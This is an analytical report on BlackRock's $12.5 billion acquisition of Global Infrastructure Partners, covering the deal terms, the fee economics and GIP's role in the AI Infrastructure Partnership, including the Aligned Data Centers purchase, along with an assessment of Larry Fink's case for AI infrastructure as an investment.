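# BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners as lead sponsors of the AI Infrastructure Partnership

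## Why BlackRock bought Global Infrastructure Partners, and on what terms

BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager. It invests other people's money, mostly in shares and bonds, and managed $15.49 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to Reuters' *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees* (2026). Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) is a New York firm that buys and runs airports, ports, energy companies and data centres. BlackRock has owned it since 1 October 2024. The two firms launched the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) in September 2024 with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, to invest in data centres for artificial intelligence and the power they need. BlackRock and GIP are among AIP's sponsors, the firms that set up a fund and recruit its investors. BlackRock had agreed to buy GIP in January 2024, eight months before AIP existed, and its reasons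 had fairly little to do with AI.

### How an infrastructure fund makes money

A pension fund that wants to own part of an airport usually commits money to an investment fund, whose manager calls for it in installments as it finds assets to buy. The manager adds borrowed money, buys the asset, tries to run it better, and some years later sells it and pays out the proceeds. The investors' money is the equity and the borrowed money is the debt. Lenders are repaid first, so the equity takes the first losses.

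Suppose a fund puts in $10 billion of equity, borrows another $10 billion, and buys $20 billion of assets. If it sells them for $25 billion, it has $15 billion left after repaying the lenders, so a 25% rise in the value of the assets gives investors a 50% gain (leaving out interest and fees). If it sells them for $15 billion, the investors lose half their money.

The manager earns a management fee and carried interest. The management fee is a yearly percentage of the money committed or managed, which it collects whether or not the assets do well. Carried interest is a share of the profits; at the customary one-fifth, the good outcome above would bring the manager and its staff $1 billion. Carried interest comes late. According to BlackRock's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, the company books carried interest only once a fund has passed its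 return threshold and a large reversal is no longer probable, and it may have to return some if later results disappoint. BlackRock mostly bought management fees, which are much steadier.

### What GIP brought

Adebayo "Bayo" Ogunlesi and his partners founded GIP in 2006. Ogunlesi had trained as a lawyer and then spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, where he ran global investment banking from 2002 to 2004. That background matters because finding deals before they go to auction depends heavily on knowing the companies and governments that own the assets. He also knew BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, from working with him decades earlier at the investment bank First Boston, according to Axios' *BlackRock gets even bigger, striking $12.5 billion deal for Global Infrastructure Partners*. A source told Axios that merger talks had begun only the previous September, which is quick for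 a deal of this size.

When BlackRock announced the purchase on 12 January 2024, GIP managed over $100 billion and held more than 40 companies. These included Gatwick, Edinburgh and Sydney airports, the Port of Melbourne, the waste and water group Suez, several renewable-energy developers and the data-centre operator CyrusOne. BlackRock's own infrastructure business, begun in 2011, managed over $50 billion. GIP was about twice that size, and BlackRock put GIP's team in charge of both businesses. S&P Global (2024) ranked the combined business second in the world, behind Australia's Macquarie. Preqin (2024), a data firm that BlackRock bought the following year, ranked it third, behind Macquarie and Brookfield.

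The two businesses overlapped only partly. Ogunlesi told the trade publication Infralogic (*Blackrock to acquire GIP for over USD 12.5bn*) that BlackRock mostly did mid-sized deals and GIP large ones, and that BlackRock's infrastructure lending went mainly to investment-grade borrowers while GIP lent to riskier ones.

BlackRock bought Global Infrastructure Partners as a general infrastructure business and added the AI plan later. In its announcement, BlackRock cited demand for better digital infrastructure, the rewiring of supply chains, decarbonisation and energy security, and governments too indebted to pay for it all. Among these reasons, it mentioned data centres once, alongside fibre broadband and cell towers, and did not mention AI. Ogunlesi did mention "the emergence of AI" to Infralogic on the day of the announcement, along with ports, railroads, renewables and liquefied natural gas.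 Axios reported that BlackRock also expected inflation to last longer than others did, and so liked assets with stable cash flows, such as airports and marine terminals.

### The price, step by step

BlackRock announced that it would pay $3 billion in cash and about 12 million of its own shares. The shares had closed at $792 the day before, which made the stock worth about $9.5 billion and the whole package about $12.5 billion. BlackRock borrowed the cash by issuing notes in March 2024. It would hold back roughly 30% of the total, all in shares, for about five years.

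BlackRock made the purchase through a new parent company, which took over its name and stock-market listing and exchanged new shares for the old ones one for one, as BlackRock (2024) explained that September. The share price had risen to about $950 by the time the deal closed on 1 October, and BlackRock recorded the purchase price in its accounts as follows.

| Part of the price | Amount | BlackRock's valuation |
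| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash at closing | about $3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Shares at closing | 6.9 million | $5.9 billion |
| Deferred shares, due by the end of 2028 | 4.0 to 5.2 million, if any | $4.2 billion at closing |

The 6.9 million shares work out to about $855 each, below the market price, because the sellers faced two years of restrictions on reselling them. The purchase cost about $13 billion in total, or $12.9 billion after subtracting GIP's cash.

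BlackRock valued GIP's existing management contracts at $1.84 billion and its relationships with investors at $820 million. It recorded most of the rest of the price, $10.3 billion, as goodwill, which is whatever a buyer pays beyond the assets it can identify and value separately. GIP's existing funds therefore account for a small part of the price, and the purchase makes sense only if GIP keeps raising and investing a lot of new money.

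The deferred shares suggest the same thing, though it is hard to tell what triggers their payment. In January 2024 BlackRock described them as subject to "certain post-closing events". In its 10-K it says that payment depends on "the agreed upon performance targets" but does not define the targets. The best clue is that BlackRock valued the obligation using forecasts of how much money would be raised and when, along with the volatility of its share price and of assets under management. Fundraising forecasts would be irrelevant unless fundraising affected the payout, so raising new funds very probably counts towards the targets. It is less certain that AIP counts. The 10-K's account of the deferred shares does not mention it, and the contract could cover all of GIP's fundraising or only certain named funds. Leaving out one of GIP's most prominent ventures would be a little odd, but AIP did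 not exist when the two sides signed.

BlackRock does not list investment returns among the main inputs. If the targets do depend on money raised, the sellers could collect their last shares by the end of 2028, well before anyone can tell whether the assets bought with that money were good investments.

BlackRock valued the deferred shares at $4.8 billion at the end of 2025, up from $4.2 billion at closing. Its own share price rose from about $950 to $1,070 over the same period. Dividing each valuation by the share price at the time gives about 4.4 million shares at closing and 4.5 million at the end of 2025. This rough calculation ignores discounting, but it suggests that BlackRock expected to pay the deferred shares and that nearly all of the increase in their value came from the share price. The increase is therefore not strong evidence that GIP was beating its targets.

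### What keeps the sellers working

An obvious risk in buying an investment firm is that the people who make it valuable can leave, and the terms deal with this quite thoroughly. GIP's owners and employees kept all the carried interest on the funds they had already raised, according to *Asset Management M&A Case Study* by Kirkland & Ellis, one of the law firms that advised GIP. This left BlackRock with no claim on the profits from those investments, but it gave GIP's people a strong reason to keep looking after them. About $650 million of the purchase price went into a retention pool for staff, so in effect the sellers paid for it.

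About 60% of the carried interest on future funds goes to the combined infrastructure team, according to Kirkland & Ellis. That would leave the other 40% for BlackRock. Infralogic, citing an executive on BlackRock's earnings call, instead described a 60:40 split between GIP's executives and BlackRock's. Kirkland & Ellis' account fits better with a deal that merged the two teams under one management.

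Ogunlesi runs the combined business, which carries the GIP name, and reports to Fink. He joined BlackRock's board in November 2024; BlackRock classed him as a non-independent director because he is also an employee. According to BlackRock's *2026 Proxy Statement*, he held 1.79 million BlackRock shares at the end of March 2026, or 1.16% of the company. That is about seven times Fink's holding and was worth about $1.9 billion at the end-2025 share price, compared with his 2025 salary and bonus of $4 million. The stake gives him less independent power than its size suggests, because each GIP seller had to sign an agreement to vote as the board recommends. He also sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the largest users of the kind of data centre that AIP exists to finance.

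Fink has emphasized that the sellers took most of their payment in stock. In BlackRock's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Larry Fink CNBC Interview* (2025), he called this part of how the company integrates the firms it buys. The two-year resale restrictions ended in October 2026, so the sellers' remaining ties to GIP are the deferred shares, the carried interest and any retention awards that have yet to vest. Fink also has a personal interest in the strategy. The proxy statement describes a long-term award to him, in the form of carried interest, that depends on the growth of BlackRock's private-markets business.

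### The fee arithmetic

BlackRock put the price at 25 to 29 times the earnings it expected GIP to make from fees in 2024, excluding the retention pool and future carried interest. It justified the price by comparing GIP with listed private-markets firms, which it said traded at 25 to 35 times. The multiple is easier to understand alongside what BlackRock earns on the rest of its assets.

When it completed the purchase, BlackRock (2024) said GIP's management fees were running at approximately $750 million a year. In its 10-K, BlackRock reports that GIP added $70 billion to its assets under management, excluding money that investors have promised but do not yet pay fees on. GIP's fees were therefore about 1.1% of those assets a year. BlackRock as a whole took in $24.2 billion of revenue in 2025, or 0.17% of the $14.0 trillion it managed at the end of the year. On these figures, GIP earned about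 six times as much per dollar managed as BlackRock as a whole.

The two ratios are calculated slightly differently. GIP's divides management fees alone, at the rate on the day of closing, by fee-paying assets, while BlackRock's divides all revenue, including performance fees and software sales, by assets at the end of 2025, after a year in which they grew a great deal. Using the average of BlackRock's assets at the start and end of 2025 raises its ratio to 0.19%. Using the "over $100 billion" of GIP assets that BlackRock quoted alongside the $750 million lowers GIP's to about 0.75%. With both adjustments, GIP still earned about four times as much per dollar of assets.

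According to BlackRock's 10-K, alternatives (infrastructure, private credit, private equity, property and hedge funds) made up 3% of its long-term assets at the end of 2025 and brought in 17% of the year's base fees and securities-lending revenue on those assets. Institutional index funds, excluding exchange-traded funds, made up 29% of the assets and brought in 6%. Alternatives therefore earned roughly 25 times as much per dollar of assets. That is a strong reason for a company whose main products are cheap index funds to want a firm like GIP, regardless of its views on infrastructure or AI.

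### What the strategy has produced so far

The assets on which GIP and BlackRock's other infrastructure teams earn fees grew only about 2% in 2025, from $109.6 billion to $112.1 billion. Clients put in a net $15.8 billion, but the teams returned $12.0 billion from sales and other payouts, and their holdings lost $3.2 billion in value before currency gains. These funds are meant to return money, so the payouts aren't a sign of trouble, but the business has to keep raising money to stay the same size. Investors had committed another $36.3 billion for infrastructure that the teams had yet to invest. That money will start to earn fees as they invest it.

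Private markets as a whole grew much faster, from $212 billion to $323 billion, but $101 billion of the increase came from acquisitions. Without acquisitions, they grew about 5%. At the end of 2025 they were still only 2.3% of the assets BlackRock managed. BlackRock does not report private markets' share of revenue separately, and the 17% of fees quoted above includes hedge funds.

Most of the acquired assets came from HPS Investment Partners, which lends directly to companies. BlackRock bought HPS on 1 July 2025 for units exchangeable into about 8.5 million BlackRock shares and valued at $8.5 billion. A further 2.8 to 4.4 million units will follow if HPS meets targets of its own. In principle, a company financing a large project can now get equity from GIP's funds and a much wider range of loans from HPS, in addition to the infrastructure loans BlackRock and GIP already offered.

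The results for 2026 look stronger, though they reflect BlackRock as a whole more than GIP. BlackRock (2026) reported second-quarter revenue 31% higher than a year earlier, which it attributed partly to rising markets and fees from HPS. But investors have worried about private lenders' exposure to software companies that AI might disrupt, and one of HPS's funds faced a wave of withdrawal requests. In October, *BlackRock books Q3 earnings beat as AI rally offsets rate hike jitters* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the pressure was easing.

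BlackRock's stated goal is revenue of more than $35 billion by 2030, with over 30% of it from private markets and technology. On the day of the October results, Fink said that BlackRock had raised $68 billion in private markets over the previous twelve months (24/7 Wall St., *BlackRock's $68 billion private markets raise signals a fee model shift*, 2026). That figure covers all types of private markets and is not directly comparable with BlackRock's 2025 net inflow of $40 billion, because money raised can include commitments that do not yet pay fees. In the same statement, Fink said that AIP had made its first deployment that quarter, two years after its launch.

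## How GIP runs the AI Infrastructure Partnership alongside BlackRock's other AI deals

AIP's first investment was in Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company that builds and runs data centres across the Americas. AIP bought Aligned together with MGX and GIP in a deal that closed on 21 July 2026. GIP was a buyer both through AIP and under its own name. The same few firms hold several roles throughout AIP, and their titles don't always show who supplies money and who has control.

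### Who does what in AIP

AIP launched on 17 September 2024 with four founders. BlackRock (2024) described three of them, BlackRock, GIP and MGX, as investors and said that the fourth, Microsoft, would bring "funding as well as expertise". The chipmaker Nvidia offered technical help but was not a founder. In March 2025 BlackRock (2025) announced that Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were joining, and that two energy companies would collaborate. The Kuwait Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, joined in June. BlackRock (2025) called it the first "financial anchor investor" from outside the founding group, meaning a large early investor whose commitment helps to attract others.

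| Participant | When it joined | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlackRock and GIP | September 2024 | Founders and sponsors |
| MGX | September 2024 | Founder and investor; also buys assets in its own name |
| Microsoft | September 2024 | Founder; provides money and expertise |
| Nvidia | September 2024 as a supporter, March 2025 as a member | Technical adviser on data-centre design |
| xAI | March 2025 | Member |
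| GE Vernova (power equipment) | March 2025 | Works on energy supply and supply-chain planning |
| NextEra Energy (electricity) | March 2025 | Works on energy supply |
| Cisco (networking) | By June 2025 | Technology partner |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | June 2025 | Anchor investor |
| Temasek (Singapore's state investor) | By October 2025 | Anchor investor |

Nvidia and xAI's role in AIP is unclear. According to Infrastructure Investor's *Nvidia and xAI join GIP’s $30bn AI Infrastructure Partnership*, they came in "as GPs", but BlackRock's announcement said only that they would join. A general partner (GP) legally controls a fund, while the limited partners supply most of the money. If Nvidia and xAI are GPs in this sense, a chipmaker and an AI developer would have a say in what AIP buys, and perhaps a share of its fees.

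Nvidia's standing seems to have risen since. By October 2025, the buyers' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, counted it among AIP's founders (*Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners*, 2025). Ropes & Gray (2026), which advised Temasek, also listed Nvidia as a founder but named xAI, along with the Kuwaitis, as a source of "additional backing". That could mean xAI has invested money, though neither firm gave an amount.

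BlackRock also described AIP as having an "open architecture" and offering access "on a non-exclusive basis", but didn't define either phrase. They most likely mean that companies outside the partnership can rent space in AIP's data centres or supply them, and that members can make similar deals elsewhere. Google, for example, could be a tenant even though Microsoft is a founder.

That doesn't make AIP neutral between suppliers, because Nvidia advises on the design of data centres and also sells the chips that go into many of them. Its influence is probably weaker at a company like Aligned, because a data-centre landlord typically provides the building, power and cooling and lets tenants choose their own chips. Milbank (2026), another law firm on the deal, described Aligned's customers as hyperscalers, ordinary businesses and "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out computing power for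 AI.

### GIP's role as manager

The founders did not name a manager for AIP in their 2024 and 2025 announcements, but most of the evidence suggests that GIP manages it. Infrastructure Investor treated AIP as one of GIP's strategies. When the Aligned deal was signed, Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) described the buyers as investors led by GIP. AIP, BlackRock and GIP also share a press contact, while MGX has its own.

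If GIP runs AIP as managers usually run infrastructure funds, a committee of senior GIP people approves each purchase, and GIP then appoints directors to the acquired company's board and oversees its budget and large projects.

In their announcements, AIP's founders have not named the people who approve investments or said whether MGX or Microsoft can block a purchase, so it is unclear how far AIP departs from this pattern. This matters because Microsoft could become a tenant of the data centres AIP buys, and its interest in low rents would then conflict with its interest as an investor in high ones. A fund would normally keep such an investor out of decisions about its own leases, but the founders have not announced any such rule for AIP.

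They have not announced AIP's fees either, or whether GIP shares them with MGX. Large early investors often bargain for discounts, so AIP's founders and anchors may well pay less than the roughly 1.1% a year GIP was earning on its fee-paying assets when BlackRock bought it.

BlackRock did not count on earnings from AIP when it priced GIP. Fink said on the company's January 2026 results call that AIP "was not part of the deal model" (transcript, *BLK Q4 2025 Earnings Call*).

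### How much money AIP has raised

AIP's investors would supply $30 billion of its headline $100 billion. The other $70 billion would be debt, or about $2.33 for every dollar of equity. At the launch, BlackRock said AIP would seek the $30 billion "over time" but gave no deadline.

AIP held its initial closing, when a fund accepts its first binding commitments, in October 2025, according to Ropes & Gray. This was 13 months after the launch and in the same month as the agreement to buy Aligned.

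Fink said on the January call that AIP had raised "over $12.5 billion from partnership founders and clients". (BlackRock's announced price for GIP was, by coincidence, also $12.5 billion.) PYMNTS's *BlackRock Says AI Partnership Raises $12.5 Billion Toward $30 Billion Goal* attributes the figure to a Bloomberg report of 15 January 2026, which relied on the same call, so the press coverage does not independently confirm it.

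The total was about 42% of the $30 billion target after 16 months. Fink did not say how much of it came from founders such as MGX and Microsoft. Their money shows that they are serious, but money from pension funds and other clients would be better evidence that BlackRock can sell AI infrastructure to investors who had no part in designing the fund. When the Aligned purchase closed in July 2026, the buyers repeated the target but did not update the amount raised.

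AIP is a fairly small part of BlackRock's fundraising plans. BlackRock wants to raise $400 billion for private markets by 2030, and AIP's equity target is 7.5% of that. GIP's latest flagship fund, GIP V, closed above its $25 billion target in July 2025, with about twice what AIP had raised six months later.

### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

Macquarie Asset Management, part of GIP's largest rival, first invested in Aligned in 2018. Aligned then had two working sites with 85 megawatts of capacity, according to Macquarie Asset Management (2026). The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can supply to computers, because power limits how much computing they can hold. By the time of the sale, Aligned had 51 campuses and more than 6,400 megawatts "of operational and planned capacity".

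AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy all of Aligned's equity on 15 October 2025. Kirkland & Ellis said that the buyers expected to finish in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approval. They finished three weeks late and gave no reason in their closing announcement. Dina (2026) called it the largest data-centre deal in history in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal*, while Aligned Data Centers (2026) called it one of the largest private investments in digital infrastructure.

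Most of Aligned's campuses are in established American data-centre markets, including Northern Virginia, Chicago, Dallas and Phoenix. Aligned also has sites in Brazil, Mexico and Chile. Chief executive Andrew Schaap and his managers stayed on, and the buyers promised the company "operational independence", so GIP doesn't have to run data centres day to day.

The $40 billion is Aligned's enterprise value, which includes its debt, so the buyers did not pay that much in cash. They did not disclose in the closing announcement how much debt Aligned carries or how much they borrowed to buy it. As a rough illustration, AIP's targets imply a mix of 30% equity and 70% debt, which would mean $12 billion of equity for a $40 billion company. AIP could have covered that alone with the money it had raised by January, and there were two other buyers. Unless the buyers used much less debt than that, AIP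 probably has money left for other purchases.

The closing announcement does not give each buyer's stake in Aligned. AIP invested the pooled money of its founders and clients, and MGX invested separately. GIP is listed as a third buyer, and since it mainly invests other people's money, other GIP funds presumably took part.

Some investors may therefore own Aligned both directly and through AIP. MGX has a direct stake, and also an indirect one if it has put money into AIP. Kuwait may be in a similar position, because Milbank advised Wren House, the Kuwait Investment Authority's direct infrastructure arm, on the purchase. Wren House could have bought a stake alongside AIP, or it could only have been looking after Kuwait's interest in the fund.

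Most of the $40 billion pays for a change of owner rather than new construction. The cash for the equity went to Macquarie's funds and their co-investors. AIP's founders had said they would invest in "new and expanded data centers", and only the $5 billion of growth capital that the three buyers committed at closing does so directly. The sale could encourage construction indirectly, since developers build more readily when they expect to find buyers. Aligned can also borrow on its own and has raised $1.18 billion through a securitization, a sale of bonds backed by a pool of assets or the income from them.

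### BlackRock's other routes into AI infrastructure

GIP owned data centres before AIP existed. It bought CyrusOne with the investment firm KKR in 2022, and like Aligned, CyrusOne builds large data centres for hyperscalers. GIP has also pursued the power company AES, and power is part of AIP's remit. Data centres are one part of what GIP's flagship funds buy, while AIP invests only in AI infrastructure.

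The venture with Meta is narrower than either. Meta is building a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus in El Paso, Texas, due to open in 2028. Funds that GIP and HPS manage own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to 金融界's *多年布局迎来收获期* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on people familiar with the deal. In July 2026, the entity holding the 80% stake set out to borrow more than $12 billion by selling bonds. Insider Monkey's *Meta (META), BlackRock (BLK) Form $14 Billion AI Data Center Venture* dates the venture's announcement to 28 July and puts its size at $14 billion.

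If the two figures cover the same costs, debt would pay for at least 86% of the project, compared with 70% in AIP's plan. Outside money funds most of Meta's campus, and BlackRock can use both GIP and HPS in one deal. 金融界 reported that BlackRock's executives see the deal as a model for later ones, in a market where Blue Owl and Blackstone had led the largest data-centre financings.

The El Paso figures also give a rough idea of how much of Aligned's capacity has been built. Neither Aligned nor Macquarie separated operational from planned capacity when the sale closed. El Paso costs about $14 billion for roughly one gigawatt, while the price of Aligned is about $6 billion per gigawatt. Finished data centres would be unlikely to sell for less than half the cost of new ones, so a large part of the 6.4 gigawatts very probably has not been built. The comparison is crude, because the El Paso figure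 may include equipment that Aligned's tenants buy for themselves, and older sites were cheaper to build.

At El Paso's cost per gigawatt, the $5 billion of growth capital would pay for about 0.36 gigawatts on its own, or 1.2 gigawatts if Aligned borrowed 70% of the total cost. Aligned will need much more capital to build everything it has planned.

In August 2026 BlackRock also joined a much larger effort around Nvidia. It and five other firms (Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) plan to mobilize more than $500 billion through new financing platforms, according to *Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs, KKR to mobilize over $500bn* (Lindholm, 2026). They aim to make Nvidia's computing systems and the infrastructure around them an asset class for investors. If the six firms divided the total equally, which they may not, BlackRock's share would be about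 $83 billion, not far short of AIP's $100 billion.

The platforms also cover computing equipment, whereas AIP's founders set out to invest in data centres and energy. Chips become outdated much faster than buildings and power connections, so investors in chips have less time to earn their money back. The platforms also show what "non-exclusive" means in practice, since Nvidia belongs to AIP but is also working with five of BlackRock's competitors.

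AIP is the only one of these routes that brings technology companies, energy companies and sovereign investors into a standing partnership that can make many purchases. Its members could help it find deals early, and Nvidia in particular should know which developers need money and which customers need space. The Aligned deal is weak evidence of this advantage, because Aligned was already a large company with a well-known owner and any big infrastructure investor could have found it.

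### How GIP divides deals between its funds

A good data-centre company could suit AIP, a GIP flagship fund or both. GIP also manages client money set aside for co-investment, which means buying a stake in an asset alongside a fund, usually for lower fees. CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund, added $2 billion to one such arrangement, GIP Redwood Co-Invest, according to IPE Real Assets. Its existing stake was worth $159.1 million at the end of 2025. Redwood invests in infrastructure generally and has no known link to AIP.

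This gives GIP a conflict of interest. If one fund pays higher fees than another, or needs a success before its next fundraising, GIP has a reason to steer the best deals towards it. Managers usually handle this with a written allocation policy on which fund gets the first chance at a deal and how funds share a deal that is too big for any one of them. A committee of investors often reviews difficult cases. AIP's founders have not described its policy in their announcements, so an outsider can't tell whether AIP gets the first look at AI deals or takes a share of those that GIP's other funds cannot finance alone.

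GIP handled its two big deals of July 2026 differently. AIP shared ownership of Aligned with MGX and, presumably, GIP's other funds. 金融界 named GIP and HPS funds as the owners of the El Paso project and did not mention AIP. AIP may be meant for companies with many customers, while GIP and HPS together take single-customer projects that rely heavily on bonds. Or AIP may have been busy with Aligned. Two deals are too few to tell.

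MGX has a similar choice between investing through AIP and investing for its own account. In September, Warner (2026) reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that MGX was seeking data centres in that region. AIP can invest there too, because its remit has covered members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Japan and Australia, since March 2025.

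## The case Fink and Ogunlesi make for AI infrastructure as an investment

Fink and Ogunlesi argued for infrastructure as an investment before they had an AI fund to raise money for, and their case for AIP mostly extends that argument to data centres and power. They hold that AI needs more of both than technology companies or indebted governments can pay for, and that private investors can fill the gap in return for steady income that keeps up with inflation and depends less on the stock market. Fink adds that people saving for retirement should be among those investors. BlackRock earns fees on any money invested as a result, and Fink (2025) acknowledged in *Larry Fink's 2025 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors* that some readers would think he was "talking [his] own book".

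### Why private investors should pay

On 12 January 2024, the day BlackRock announced the GIP purchase, Ogunlesi told analysts that "we are about to enter the golden age of infrastructure" (Basar, 2024, *BlackRock Prepares for 'Golden Age of Infrastructure'*). On the same call, Fink repeated the argument in BlackRock's announcement that indebted governments would need private money.

At AIP's launch that September, Fink called data centres and power a "multi-trillion-dollar long-term investment opportunity", but did not say how many trillions or over what period. Ogunlesi described AI's needs as "one manifestation" of a wider need for private capital. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in the same BlackRock announcement that the spending was more than "any single company or government can finance".

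In his March 2025 letter, Fink put the world's need for new infrastructure at $68 trillion by 2040, which he compared to building America's interstate highways and first transcontinental railroad every six weeks for 15 years. He argued that governments could not borrow that much without risking a debt spiral, and that even the largest technology companies were not equipped to finance it, because a single AI data centre can cost $40 billion to $50 billion. He added that technology executives often told him they would rather focus on inventing things than on financing buildings.

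The $68 trillion covers infrastructure of every kind, so it is poor evidence of how much AI needs. The executives told him their preference, which could change if outside money became expensive. A year later, Fink (2026) observed in *Larry Fink’s 2026 Annual Chairman’s Letter to Investors* that even the "Magnificent 7", the giant American technology companies, turn to the capital markets when they build data centres. That is true, but they can raise money there by selling their own bonds. Fink's argument therefore supports a need for outside money more clearly than a need for equity from a fund like AIP.

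In a January 2026 television interview, Fink said of BlackRock's work with hyperscalers: "We’re building the shell and infrastructure; they build the inside" (transcript, BlackRock's *Q4 Earnings* (2026)). That July he put the full cost of a data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt (transcript, *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink* (2026)). BlackRock's El Paso venture with Meta costs only about $14 billion for roughly one gigawatt. Computing equipment probably explains most of the difference. If so, investors in the shell pay for about a quarter of a large AI data centre, and the technology company has to fund the rest.

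Fink has used several other totals. In October 2025 he said BlackRock estimated $1.5 trillion for data centres and power alone (BlackRock's *Q3 2025 Earnings* (2025)). At the Milken Institute's conference in May 2026 he spoke of roughly $10 trillion in capital spending this decade, according to Foley's *What we took home from Milken week* (2026). BlackRock gives the same $10 trillion figure for America's infrastructure as a whole, so Fink's total very likely includes much more than AI.

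His account of where the money will come from has changed more. In March 2025 he wrote that more capital was sitting idle than at any time in his career, including about $25 trillion in American bank accounts and money-market funds. In October 2026 he said he was seeing the first real shortage of capital in 50 years, according to 金融界's *贝莱德CEO：对数据中心的恐惧“基于错误信息”* (2026), and he blamed governments' growing demand for credit. Both statements could be right, because savings held in a bank account aren't being used to buy a developer's bonds. A shortage both helps and hurts a fund like AIP, because investors with capital can demand better terms, but a fund that plans to borrow $70 billion of its $100 billion has to pay more for its debt.

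### What investors are supposed to get

In January 2024, Ogunlesi cited GIP's own record as evidence, saying that its mature funds had yielded an average of 8% a year over the previous 15 years, when interest rates were mostly low. He also said that infrastructure returns do not rise and fall with those of other assets, and that infrastructure holds up in bad times because it provides an essential service; people keep using water and electricity in a recession, for example.

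Fink's 2025 letter listed three benefits of investing in infrastructure: tolls and utility payments typically rise with inflation, returns are far less volatile than those of shares, and putting even 10% of a portfolio into infrastructure has historically raised the portfolio's overall return. He also warned that private assets may carry greater risk.

GIP built its record on assets such as airports, ports and pipelines, so how far that record applies to AI depends on how closely data centres resemble them. An airport serves millions of passengers, while a large AI data centre may have a single tenant. Fink's answer is that the leases are long. He said in January 2026 that hyperscalers were signing for 15 to 20 years. A tenant with such a lease normally owes rent even if its AI products disappoint, so the owner can earn a steady income without predicting which AI company will win.

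This is probably the best part of the case, but the lease doesn't provide everything on Fink's list. Rent keeps up with inflation only if the contract provides for increases. The owner also depends on the tenant staying solvent and on the building still being useful when the lease ends. The claim about correlation is weaker still, because the likely tenants include some of the largest companies in the stock market. If AI revenue fell far short of expectations, their shares would fall and new data centres would become harder to let at the same time.

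Infrastructure's low volatility also comes partly from how it is measured. Fink acknowledged in his letter that nobody updates the value of a bridge every day. An asset appraised a few times a year will look steadier than a share that trades every second, even if the underlying businesses are equally risky.

Fink has since extended the idea of an asset class from buildings to computing. At the Milken conference he predicted a market in compute futures, contracts that set a price now for computing power delivered later. In July 2026 he said capital markets should also finance chip purchases. By October, according to 金融界, he wanted to create a $15 trillion market by securitizing GPUs, the processors that run AI. That is about as much as BlackRock manages in total. Ogunlesi's 2024 arguments hardly apply to such a market, since chips lose value quickly and have no long history of producing steady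 income.

### Why savers should own them

More than half of the money BlackRock manages is for retirement, and Fink's 2025 letter proposed changing how people invest it. He suggested that the standard portfolio, traditionally about 60% shares and 40% bonds, might become 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% private assets, including infrastructure, property and private credit. He wanted private assets in 401(k)s, the workplace retirement accounts of many Americans. He proposed starting with target-date funds, which adjust their investments as the saver's chosen retirement year approaches, because a saver who won't need the money for decades can accept assets that are hard to sell.

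According to the letter, traditional pension funds, which have long owned private assets, beat 401(k)s by about half a percentage point a year. BlackRock estimated that an extra half point over 40 years would leave a saver with 14.5% more money, enough for nine more years of retirement. The arithmetic behind the nine years is reasonable, because money that a retiree hasn't yet spent keeps earning. At a 5% return, savings that would last 25 years would last almost 34 if they were 14.5% larger.

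Fink's argument is weak where it attributes the half point to private assets. He wrote that private assets were "one reason" for the pension funds' lead, but then credited private assets with all nine years. Pension funds differ from 401(k)s in other ways, including their costs and who makes the decisions.

Fink has also been inconsistent about how much savers should hold in private assets. In an October 2025 interview, he agreed that these assets would make retirement accounts less liquid and said that people should therefore not put 20%, 40% or 50% of a portfolio into them. He suggested 5%, while still talking about an extra half point a year. A 5% holding is safer, but to add half a point to the whole portfolio's return, it would have to beat whatever it replaced by 10 percentage points a year, which is implausible. A 20% holding would need to beat it by 2.5 points.

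In April 2026 he repeated that nobody was suggesting a huge allocation (transcript, BlackRock's *Q1* interview). He also described a 5% limit on how much investors could withdraw from a private credit fund in any one period, and defended it as protection for the other 95%. Under such a limit, investors in an illiquid fund may have to wait to get their money back.

Fink's 2026 letter made a broader social argument. He wrote that since 1989, a dollar in American shares had grown to more than 15 times the value of a dollar tied to median wages. AI could repeat that pattern on a larger scale, he argued, enriching the companies that build it and their investors, unless more people became owners. Hoffman (2026), in *BlackRock CEO on paying for ‘America First’*, emphasized the letter's call for investors to invest more of their money at home. Fink's example was his parents, a shoe-store owner and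 a teacher, whose savings helped finance America's postwar growth and, by the time they retired, were enough to support them comfortably past 100.

By July 2026 he was telling television viewers about data centres specifically: "I promise you these are going to be great investments for individuals".

The inequality argument is hard to reconcile with the promise of steady income. Someone who owns part of a data centre on a 20-year lease gets rent, which doesn't go up if the tenant makes large profits from AI. Those gains go to the tenant's shareholders. A saver who wants a share of AI's profits would get more of them from an ordinary index fund, which BlackRock also sells for a much lower fee.

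### Electricity as the limit on AI

Fink treats power as the limit on AI because demand for it can grow much faster than supply. In his 2025 letter he wrote that one data centre can draw a gigawatt, enough for all of Honolulu on the hottest day of the year. A high-voltage power line can take 13 years to get approved, about four times as long as in China. Utilities in Utah, Ohio and Texas had warned that AI would push their grids past capacity, and Silicon Valley's local utility had stopped taking requests from new data centres. *BlackRock CEO sounds the alarm to Trump...* (Fore, 2025) reports that Fink also said the US would run out of electricians, which he blamed on data centres and immigration policy, at the energy conference CERAWeek in March 2025.

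Fink favours building almost every kind of power, though his emphasis has shifted. In his 2025 letter, he stressed that wind and solar could not supply reliable power alone without better storage. He wrote that more than half of data centres' electricity would have to come from sources that operators can turn on when needed, and he argued for nuclear power, particularly small modular reactors. Axios' *BlackRock's Larry Fink treads cautiously in letter that shies from politics* (2025) noted that he defended clean technology on grounds of competition and wrote little about climate.

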